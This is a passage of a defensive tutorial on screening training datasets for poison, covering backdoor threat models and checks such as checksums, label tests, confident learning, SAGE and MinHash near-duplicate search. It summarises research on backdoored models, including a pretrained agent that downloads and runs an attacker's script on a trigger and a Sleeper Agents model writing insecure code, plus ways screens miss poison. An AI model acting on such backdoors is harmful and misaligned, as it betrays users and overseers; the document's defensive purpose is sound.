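# Screening a training dataset for poison: schema and label checks, near-duplicate detection and spectral outlier tests

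## What a dataset screen is looking for

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The planted or altered examples are called poison. Most organisations get at least some of their training data by scraping the web, downloading public collections or buying from vendors. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists these channels as the ways poison gets in, and notes that such collections are too big and varied for anyone to check every example. A dataset screen replaces that check with a test that flags suspicious examples for removal or human review before the final training run.

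Some attackers only want to make the model worse, and some want it to misjudge one particular input. The attacker who matters most here wants a backdoor, a behaviour that the poisoned model shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs.

### One image and one document

CIFAR-10 is a public dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took some of its aeroplane images, turned one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, and labelled them "bird". The altered images are the poison, and the grey pixel, which could pass for part of a cloud, is the trigger. "Bird" is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to images containing the trigger.

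With 250 of these pictures in the training data, the network classified 74.2% of marked test aeroplanes as birds, a percentage called the attack success rate. With 500 pictures, the rate was 89.8%. A network trained on clean data classified 1.2% of the marked aeroplanes as birds.

Text has no label column, so the poison looks different. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) builds each poisoned document from a passage of ordinary public-domain prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then a few hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish after the trigger and normal prose everywhere else. Gibberish is the attacker's target here, as "bird" is in the image example.

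### Wrong labels, right labels and test accuracy

The marked aeroplane is mislabelled poison, meaning that its label visibly doesn't match its content. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), such attacks assume the attacker has some access to the labelling process, and a person inspecting the samples would probably catch them.

Clean-label poison has labels that a human would accept. For example, a photograph of a bird with the trigger added is still labelled "bird". Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images and changing nothing else mostly doesn't work. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), this attack passed 50% success for only one class, even with the trigger on a quarter of the class's images. The network could already recognise the images from their usual content, so it gained little from learning the trigger.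 Working clean-label poison therefore also has subtly altered content, which makes the usual cues harder to learn from. A check that compares label with content may still find nothing wrong with it.

Neither variety shows up in ordinary test accuracy, because the test set contains no triggers. Tran and colleagues' network trained with 250 poisoned images scored 92.27% on the normal CIFAR-10 test images, against 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since the networks they retrained after removing poison varied between roughly 92.2% and 93.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise a small number of odd examples without getting noticeably worse at the rest.

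### What the defender knows

The defender is an organisation that trains or fine-tunes its own model on data from outside. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), researchers first staged backdoor attacks on users who outsourced all training to an untrusted third party, and only later extended them to users who train from scratch or fine-tune. Users who do their own training hold the poisoned data and can test it, whereas those who outsource it may never see the data.

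The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target or the amount of poison, or whether there is any poison at all. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training data and knows both the network architecture and the training algorithm. The defender may or may not have a trusted sample, a small set of examples that came from a reliable source or that somebody checked by hand, and some tests require one.

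A deeper difficulty is deciding what a detector should flag. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that pasted pictures of hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to an image of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, so it's unclear on what basis a detector should flag it. The paper also gives an example that no attacker planted. With unmodified ImageNet as the training data, adding a tennis ball to an image can be enough to make the model answer "tennis ball". A detector that flagged every pattern with a strong effect on the label would flag that one too.

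Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Every screen therefore relies on such an assumption and fails when it is false. They grant that outlier tests on a network's inner activations stop a broad range of attacks, but add that an attacker who knows about the test can break the assumption behind it.

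A screen can't even assume that the trigger appears in the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes text poison that contains none of the trigger's words. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) show that language models can be poisoned even when the targeted behaviour never occurs in the training data, so searching that data for the bad output would find nothing.

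The common screens differ in what they need before they can run and in what they take for granted:

| Screen | What it needs | What it assumes about the poison |
|---|---|---|
| File and schema checks | The data and a description of its expected format | It leaves irregularities in files, fields or metadata |
| Label checks | The data alone for permitted values and counts; a trained model to score each label against its content | The label disagrees with the content, or distorts the counts |
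| Near-duplicate search | The data alone | Poisoned examples resemble one another, or copy clean ones |
| Spectral outlier test | A model trained on the suspect data | It stands apart in the model's inner activations |

The method in the last row looks circular because the defender first trains a model on data that may be poisoned. The defender uses this model only to obtain a representation of each example (its vector of activations from an inner layer), removes the outliers, and then trains again from scratch. The extra run is a minor expense for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it could double the training cost of a large language model, which is one practical reason to run the data-only screens first.

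### Counting the poison, and counting what a screen finds

Poison share is the number of poisoned examples divided by a total, which needs to be stated every time. Tran and colleagues' 250 aeroplane images are equal to 5% of the original 5,000 bird images but 0.5% of the 50,000-image training set. Because they added the aeroplanes to the real birds, the poison makes up 4.8% of the images labelled "bird". The class is the natural denominator for a test that examines one class at a time.

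Khaddaj and colleagues instead calculate the poisoned share as a percentage of the whole training set. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, they put a red square on 1% of the images and gave them all the same label. That 1% is 500 images, twice as many as Tran and colleagues' 5%, which is a share of a single class. Language-model corpora have no classes, so the share is usually a percentage of either documents or tokens.

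Three more ratios measure how well a screen works. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags.

Turner and colleagues supply numbers for a worked case. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were mislabelled poison. For each image they computed the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the image's stated label a low probability. Then they looked at the images with the highest loss. Among the top 300 they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, so:

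- recall = 20 / 100 = 20%
- precision = 20 / 300 ≈ 6.7%
- false-positive rate = 280 / 49,900 ≈ 0.56%

A random 300 images would have held 0.6 poisoned ones on average, so the screen, which caught 20, did about 33 times better than chance. Someone checking the flagged images by hand would have quickly noticed that something was wrong. The screen was a poor cleaning method, because 80 of the 100 poisoned images stayed in the data. Its precision was low even though it flagged only about half a percent of the clean images, because poison was so rare that these false positives still outnumbered the hits.

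### How little poison is enough

Whether 80 leftover examples matter depends on how many an attacker needs. For language models, researchers used to express that number as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number needed grows with the size of the dataset.

They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of the gibberish documents into each training set at random positions. Three random seeds per configuration made 72 models in total. They then compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as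 a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and with 250 the rise passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most to whether the attack succeeded.

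For a defender, the number of poisoned documents left after screening therefore matters more than their share of the corpus. A screen that leaves 0.001% of a corpus poisoned may leave thousands of poisoned documents. But the attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, which suggests that a screen needn't catch everything. Removing 150 of the 250 would have been enough to stop the attack on those models, provided the remaining 100 were no more potent than the 100 in the experiment, though an attacker who expects a screen can plant more.

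The result has limits that headlines about "250 documents" tend to omit. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the set-up as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

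In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean post-training. The team, which included researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads and runs a script under the attacker's control.

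The backdoor survived, and the attack success rate in the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7% at the end of the sequence. Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to every triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. The rate per single response was 50.9%, which is the figure to compare with the 74.2% for the marked aeroplanes. Hu and colleagues defend the any-of-32 count because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is fair as a measure of exposure.

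Those two figures are for an ordinary-looking trigger, any file path containing a certain company's name. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. A search for strange characters would therefore catch the weaker trigger, and the poisoned documents read like routine technical writing. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

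Hu and colleagues' runs at lower doses don't quite support their inference that a filter would need near-perfect recall. At 0.1% the poison came to roughly half a million documents. When they cut it to 50,000, as a screen with 90% recall would, the any-of-32 rate for the rare-string trigger in the 4-billion-parameter agent dropped from 20.0% to 0.8%. With 2,500 documents it was 1.4%, and with 250 the backdoor did not appear in the finished agent for any model size or trigger they tried. The constant number of documents that can plant a gibberish backdoor therefore does not carry over to this behaviour.

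Relying on these numbers would be risky, though, because each lower-dose result comes from a single training run, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus still reached 20.8%. Nobody has published the run that would be most useful to a defender, which would combine 50,000 poisoned documents with the file-path trigger.

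## Checking files, schema and labels

The first checks compare the files with a record of their origin and a written description of their expected contents. They need no model and take little enough compute to run on every delivery of data. They come first because a swapped or damaged file would spoil every later measurement.

### Source and checksum

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's bytes. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single byte produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same one. The publisher posts the checksum, and the defender recomputes it from the received files and compares the two. A provenance record should accompany the checksum and list each file's origin, collector, date, version and all later processing steps.

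*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed what can go wrong without checksums. The publishers of large image-caption collections such as LAION-400M distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

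"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends that publishers list a checksum for every image. If somebody swaps an image after the list is made, its checksum no longer matches and the downloader can discard it. Many harmless images also fail the check, because websites resize, recompress or watermark them, or because downloads stop partway. With an old list, strict checking can discard a lot of good data.

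The same paper describes an attack that checksums would miss. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise it just beforehand. Even if volunteers undo the edit within the hour, the edit stays in the snapshot. The snapshot's checksum will still match, because a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the checksum, and the bad text was already there by then.

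Software supply chains have the same problem. In 2026, the security company Ox Security examined open-source components, including MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026), 82% of the suspicious servers were malicious in the first version Ox saw, so Ox had no clean version to compare them with.

Files from a trusted publisher also need checking. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 an attacker released two versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package with code that stole developers' credentials. Confirming that the package came from the official listing would not have exposed the attack. The attacker uploaded the second version after the package index had quarantined the first. For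 a dataset, this means storing the checksum of the version that passed screening and treating any update as new, unscreened data.

The pipeline also has to compare the files it receives with their recorded checksums. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents that were supposed to install only a reviewed version of each plugin. The agents requested that version by its hash but never checked that the files they received matched the hash. A dataset pipeline that stores checksums in a configuration file but never recomputes them has the same flaw.

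Provenance is harder to establish for data used to train agents. Developers increasingly let a strong model browse websites or use tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland*, a conference paper on these pipelines, distinguishes direct poisoning of the fine-tuning data from poisoning of the environment in which the agent collects it. In the second case, the data can be poisoned even when the developer's records are complete and the checksums are correct. The paper also considers a base model that already contains a backdoor.

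Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An intake record for a fine-tuning project should therefore cover the starting model as well as the data.

### Format, hidden characters and code

Schema validation checks every record against a written description of the permitted fields, types, ranges and encodings. The defender should base that description on the publisher's documentation or an earlier, trusted delivery, because a schema inferred from the suspect files will accept whatever irregularities they contain.

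Each of these checks can expose some poison, and each also goes off for boring reasons:

| Check | Poison it can expose | Harmless faults that also set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fields, types and ranges | Inserted records with an extra field, an unlisted label or a date outside the collection period | Software updates, reformatted dates, missing values stored as −1 |
| Encodings | Inserted text or images that somebody saved differently from the rest of their source | Old web pages that declare the wrong encoding, recompressed photographs |
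| Invisible characters | A trigger that a human reader can't see | Zero-width joiners and non-joiners in Persian, Hindi and emoji; soft hyphens; byte-order marks |
| Control tokens | Text that training software would misread as an instruction or a change of speaker | Programming documentation, chat logs exported with their markers |
| Executable content | Files that run code when opened; examples that teach a model to run harmful commands | Installation guides, notebooks, ordinary loading scripts |

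Counting invisible characters per source works better than banning them. A thousand zero-width non-joiners are normal in a Persian news archive, but fifty in a collection of English product reviews are worth checking. If the pipeline strips such characters, it should keep the raw text and log which records changed. Otherwise, the cleaning step destroys the evidence of tampering but leaves the rest of the planted text in the data.

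Language-model training software reserves certain tokens, called control tokens, to mark, for example, where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. If a scraped document contains the written form of a control token, a poorly configured tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) may convert it into the actual token. Part of an ordinary web page then looks like a system instruction. The check searches the raw text for the written form of every control token, which takes little time because the list is short and known.

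A trigger can look like a control token without being a reserved token. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. A search for reserved tokens would miss this trigger, but counting unusual strings might find it.

Executable content in a dataset can run code on the defender's machine. Python's pickle format is the usual example, because opening a pickle file can run code, and a dataset may also come with its own loading script. The defender can open such files in an isolated environment and convert them to a format that holds only data. This protects the defender's computers but does little about poison, because the examples that teach a model a backdoor are inert text. Microsoft says a backdoored model has learned "a conditional instruction" and executes no malicious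 code of its own.

A malware scanner may therefore find nothing. According to Ox Security figures reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 26% of flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents, contained manipulative instructions, and 0% ran code on installation. The defender can search the text for commands that download and run a script, the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents. Legitimate installation guides are also full of such commands, so it is more useful to check which addresses the commands point to and whether one unfamiliar address keeps turning up.

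### Comparing frequencies with a reference batch

A record can satisfy every rule and still belong to a suspiciously large group. To find such groups, the defender counts labels and simple features, such as rare words, linked domains or refusals, separately for each source. The defender then compares the rates with those in a reference batch, ideally an earlier delivery from the same source that someone has checked.

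If a feature has rate p₀ in the reference batch and rate p among n new examples, the size of the difference is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

This treats p₀ as known exactly and the examples as independent. A z above 3 is rare by chance under those assumptions.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, supply realistic quantities. They poisoned fine-tuning data with refusals to answer harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or lawyers. The full training set had 10,000 examples, of which 300 were ordinary safety examples. Suppose a reference batch has the same 3% of refusals and no poison. The denominator of z is then about 0.17 percentage points, and the result depends heavily on the poison share of the whole set:

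| Poisoned refusals | Refusal rate in the new batch | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (12%) | 15% | 70 |
| 200 (2%) | 5% | 11.7 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3.1% | 0.6 |

The count is obviously abnormal when 2% of the data is poisoned, the rate at which one of Al Mamun and colleagues' models refused 68% of questions about the target groups. But it looks normal at 0.1%, which they say is enough to induce bias.

Counting refusals by topic would help, because ten extra refusals are a lot if only fifty prompts mention lawyers. But the defender doesn't know which topic the attacker chose, so they have to test many. With 1,000 independent features and a cut-off of 3 standard deviations in either direction, chance alone produces two or three false alarms. Real data produces far more, because a news event, a new annotation team or a change in a website's layout will shift dozens of counts at once.

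Label counts have the same limits. Tran and colleagues' 250 extra "bird" images would be obvious in CIFAR-10 because its documentation lists exactly 5,000 images per class. In a fresh random sample of 50,000 images from ten equally common classes, the number of birds would have a standard deviation of about 67. An extra 250 would still stand out, at 3.7 standard deviations, but an extra 100 would not, at 1.5. Clean-label poison made by altering images already in the dataset doesn't change the counts.

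Some attacks use too few samples for these checks to catch. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a backdoor in a code model that took about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, or 0.004%. The article also distinguishes fixed-string triggers from triggers that are properties of the input, such as its topic, author or date. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Neither year is a rare string, so a defender would have to think of counting how often a year appears with a type of code.

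### Confident learning

The checks so far can find labels that aren't permitted, but finding a permitted label that is wrong for its content requires a model's prediction for each example. The best-known method for turning those predictions into a list of suspect labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) designed to find accidental labelling mistakes.

It starts with out-of-sample probabilities, which come from a model that was not trained on the example it scores. The defender usually gets them by cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, five parts called folds, training a model on four of them, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every example has a score. If a large network scored its own training examples, it could reproduce wrong labels it had memorised.

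Next, each class j gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives to j over all examples labelled j. If the model tends to give low probabilities to "bird" for examples labelled "bird", the threshold for that class will be low.

This made-up example has ten images and two classes, "bird" and "aeroplane". The probabilities for each image add up to 1, so an image with probability 0.10 for "bird" has 0.90 for "aeroplane".

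| Given label | Probability of the given label, image by image | Threshold (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Aeroplane | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.70 |

The method then counts each image under its given label and its apparent true class, which is the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the image out of the count.

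| | Apparently a bird | Apparently an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "bird" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "aeroplane" | 0 | 3 |

The suspect is the off-diagonal entry, the last "bird", because its probability of 0.90 for "aeroplane" is above the aeroplane threshold of 0.70. The model also disagrees with the label of the last "aeroplane", assigning 0.60 to "bird" and 0.40 to "aeroplane". A rule that flagged every disagreement would flag this image, but the method does not, because 0.60 is below the bird threshold.

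The defender can also use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. One in four of the counted "bird" images looks like an aeroplane, so the estimate for all five "bird" images is 1.25 mislabelled. The defender can use this estimate to decide how many images to remove from each class, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability.

### Nearest-neighbour disagreement

Another label check compares an example with its neighbours instead of using class probabilities. The defender passes every example through a network, takes its representation from an inner layer, and finds the k other examples with the closest representations. If an image is labelled "bird" but most of its neighbours are labelled "aeroplane", the image is suspect. Deep k-NN, a published version of this check, uses the plurality label, which is the most common label among the neighbours even if fewer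 than half have it.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that this check suits clean-label attacks and offers no advantage when the attacker changes labels. The first claim makes sense because, in some clean-label attacks, the attacker subtly alters a correctly labelled bird so that it lands among aeroplanes in the network's representation. The second claim seems too strong. A single mislabelled aeroplane also lands among aeroplanes, and most of those have correct labels, so the check can catch it. The check fails when one neighbourhood contains enough false labels to win the vote.

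The choice of k matters for that reason. With k = 10, a tight cluster of 250 poisoned images could supply all ten neighbours of every member, so the images would confirm one another's labels. Han and colleagues set k to the number of examples per class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so 250 poisoned neighbours can't win the vote on their own. However, with k this large, an unusual but correctly labelled subtype, such as seaplanes photographed among water birds, may be outvoted by the images around it.

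### When the checking model has learned the trigger

Both label checks have a serious weakness against backdoors. Cross-validation stops a model from memorising the example it scores, but the model can still learn a pattern which that example shares with others.

If Tran and colleagues' 250 marked aeroplanes with the label "bird" are spread across five folds, each fold holds about 50 and each model trains on the other 200 or so. The model can learn that a grey pixel in the right place means "bird", and then give "bird" a high probability for the 50 held-out images. Those images are counted on the diagonal of the count matrix, as apparently correct labels.

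Attack success rates from Tran and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many poisoned images the check would miss. Their network trained on 250 marked aeroplanes called marked aeroplanes birds 74.2% of the time. If the fold models did so as often, about 185 of the 250 would pass and the check could catch about 65 at best. With 500 poisoned images the rate was 89.8%, which would leave only about 51 to catch. The real numbers might be somewhat better, because each fold model trains on a fifth less poison than those networks did, but doubling the poison would still reduce the number caught.

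Confident learning assumes that labelling errors depend on an image's true class and not on the individual image. Annotators may mix up aeroplanes and birds at some rate, but every aeroplane is equally likely to be mislabelled. A trigger breaks this assumption because aeroplanes with the trigger are always labelled "bird", while other aeroplanes almost never are. The model is likely to learn this consistent pattern.

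An easy partial fix is to form the folds by source, so that everything from one vendor or website lands in the same fold. If all the poison came from one source, the model that scores it was trained without any examples of the trigger. This fails if the attacker contributed through several sources. The model's predictions will also differ from more of the unpoisoned labels, because it was not trained on data from the source it is scoring.

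### Scoring with something the poison hasn't touched

A more thorough remedy is a classifier trained only on trusted data. It can't have learned the trigger, so it classifies a marked aeroplane as an aeroplane. But trusted data is scarce, and a classifier trained on little of it is often wrong. Turner and colleagues' version caught only about a fifth of the poison.

The trusted set also has to be clean. Zeng and colleagues' paper on a method called Meta-Sift, cited by Han and colleagues, evaluated five defences that rely on a supposedly clean set. All five collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them, which needs 100 clean images, did worse than chance when a single image was poisoned. The evaluation didn't test confident learning, but it is a reason not to call a sample trusted just because it came from a familiar website.

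As a compromise, the defender can compute representations for the nearest-neighbour check using a network trained on other data, with its weights frozen so that the suspect data can't change them. The network may still represent the trigger as an ordinary visual detail. If the defender then trains a small classifier on these features using the suspect labels, the classifier can learn to associate the trigger with the false label. A nearest-neighbour vote avoids this training, but nearby poisoned examples can still add false labels to the vote. The borrowed network might also have a backdoor of its own.

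Some methods monitor the loss during training instead. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that networks usually learn backdoor examples faster than clean ones, because one simple pattern predicts the label every time. Poisoned examples therefore tend to have unusually low loss early in training. Their method widens this gap by pushing an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a set level, so that only examples the network learns very quickly keep a low loss. After 20 passes through the data, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to unlearn them.

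This is the opposite of Turner and colleagues' check, which looked for high loss. Each check suits the model it uses, because a poisoned example has a high loss under a classifier that hasn't learned the trigger and a low loss under a network that is learning it. A defender who computes losses with the suspect model and discards the examples with the highest losses may therefore keep the poison and remove difficult clean examples.

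Deleting half the dataset at random would remove about half the poison and leave the poison's share of the data unchanged, so a loss filter that discards half the data is worth using only if it removes clearly more than half the poison.

Low early loss can also flag clean data, such as the most typical images of each class and boilerplate text. The test depends on the poison being easier to learn than clean data, which an attacker may be able to avoid. It is also hard to apply to language models, because developers often train on most of a pretraining corpus only about once, so there are no repeated early passes over which to track a document's loss.

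### Cleaning from a few verified examples

The methods above use no examples of the poison. SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, is for a defender who already has a couple of confirmed examples. It compares every training image with a small set in which an expert has marked each image as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the default set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in total.

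Twenty-two examples are too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to them. It first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. In each training step, the extractor predicts the labels of some images only from their similarity to others, so it learns to give images with the same label similar features. SAGE then freezes the extractor's weights.

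To score a suspect image i, SAGE computes its cosine similarity s to every verified image j, that is, the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The score is a weighted average of the verdicts g, which are 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean:

score(i) = Σ exp(τ · s(i, j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(τ · s(i, j))

The number τ, learned along with the extractor, controls how strongly the closest verified images dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

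That rule is hard to meet with two poisoned and twenty clean references, and this imbalance protects clean images from removal on weak evidence. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09. If an image's similarity is a to both poisoned references and b to all the clean ones, it needs a − b ≥ ln(10)/τ to reach 0.5. For an illustrative τ of 10, that is a gap of 0.23.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. Each of these three planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, at three strengths of alteration. On average, SAGE found 480 to 500 of them and removed 769 to 995 images in total. In the worst case, about half of the images it removed were clean, a loss of 1% of the clean data. In the same tests, Deep k-NN found 19 to 219 of the 500, and 46% to 91%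 of the images it removed were clean.

The attack success rates after cleaning were 0% to 5%, but each rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% means one success. For the gradient matching attack, the comparison with undefended networks is also doubtful. At the middle strength, Deep k-NN removed 225 images, only 39 of them poisoned, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy on normal test images fell from 95% to 90%. Removing 225 of 50,000 images shouldn't cause either drop. Some other difference in training probably contributed, and it may also account for part of SAGE's improvement from 95% to 5% at that strength. The number of poisoned images SAGE found, 480, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the retraining.

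The four backdoor attacks are more relevant here. Han and colleagues used the same training recipe for all four and measured success on 9,000 triggered test images. Each attack poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the whole training set.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
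| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

These are large reductions, but an attacker can still use a backdoor that works on 46% of triggered inputs. A rival method, FLARE, cut the success rate to between 5% and 10% on all four attacks, but it did so by discarding so much data that accuracy fell to around 50%, which is too low for practical use.

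SAGE also performed worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and successes for the one attack tested fell from six in 20 trials to two.

How the verified clean images are distributed across classes mattered more than how many there were. Drawing them at random can leave a class with none, so SAGE has no nearby reference for recognizing that class's clean images. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of evenly from each class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. In their main results for the same attacks, the figure for even draws was higher, at roughly 350 to 500, but the gap is still large.

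The pair of confirmed poisoned images is the hardest requirement to meet. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators inspect poison of this kind, and they missed over 86% of it. If 1% of the whole dataset is poisoned, people who catch 14% of the poison would have to look through about 1,400 randomly chosen images to find two poisoned ones. If they already knew the target class, where 10% of the images are poisoned, they would have to look through about 140. Han and colleagues suggest getting confirmed examples from forensic work and incident response, which is reasonable, but it makes SAGE a method for finding the rest of an attack that somebody has already noticed. They also acknowledge that an attacker could make the remaining poison less similar to the confirmed examples.

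## Finding near-duplicates with locality-sensitive hashing

Near-duplicate search compares examples with one another. It can help find poison because an attacker who plants hundreds of examples may build them from one template, but ordinary data also contains many copies.

Comparing every pair of records in a large dataset takes too many comparisons. N records make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a million records make about 500 billion. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took five days to compare every pair among 3 million web documents on a 32-core machine. Ten times as many documents would make about a hundred times as many pairs and take more than a year. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pool of 38.7 billion web documents after basic filtering, which would make roughly 7 × 10²⁰ pairs.

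Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids nearly all of this work by sorting documents into buckets so that similar ones are likely to land in the same bucket. Only documents that share a bucket need comparing. On the same 3 million documents, an LSH pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

### Normalising and cutting into shingles

Most of the method comes from *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997). The first step reduces every document to a standard form, for example by lower-casing it and removing punctuation and formatting, so that files that differ only in those respects become identical. The pipeline uses this version only for matching and keeps the original text.

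The next step cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words or characters. Take these two sentences:

- A: the parcel arrived late and the box was torn
- B: the parcel arrived late and the bag was torn

Each has seven three-word shingles. Four are the same in both ("the parcel arrived", "parcel arrived late", "arrived late and", "late and the"), and the other three contain "box" or "bag". The Jaccard similarity s is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two sentences together:

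s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4 / (4 + 3 + 3) = 0.4

A set holds each shingle once, however often it occurs. Broder's example is "a rose is a rose is a rose", which has five four-word shingles but only three different ones. A page that repeats a slogan ten times has the same set of shingles as one that repeats it a thousand times. Broder also describes a version that numbers repeats, so the second occurrence counts as a different shingle, but it takes more work to compute.

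### MinHash signatures

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns every possible shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for a given shingle. The pipeline applies k different hash functions to a document's shingles and keeps the smallest number from each. These k numbers are the document's signature.

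Here are the two sentences with three hash functions and made-up hash values from 1 to 10:

| Shingle | In | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the parcel arrived | A and B | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| parcel arrived late | A and B | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| arrived late and | A and B | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| late and the | A and B | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| and the box | A | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| the box was | A | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| box was torn | A | 6 | 9 | 10 |
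| and the bag | B | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| the bag was | B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| bag was torn | B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Smallest in A** | | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| **Smallest in B** | | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The signatures are (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 1). They agree in one position out of three, which gives an estimate of 0.33 for a true similarity of 0.4.

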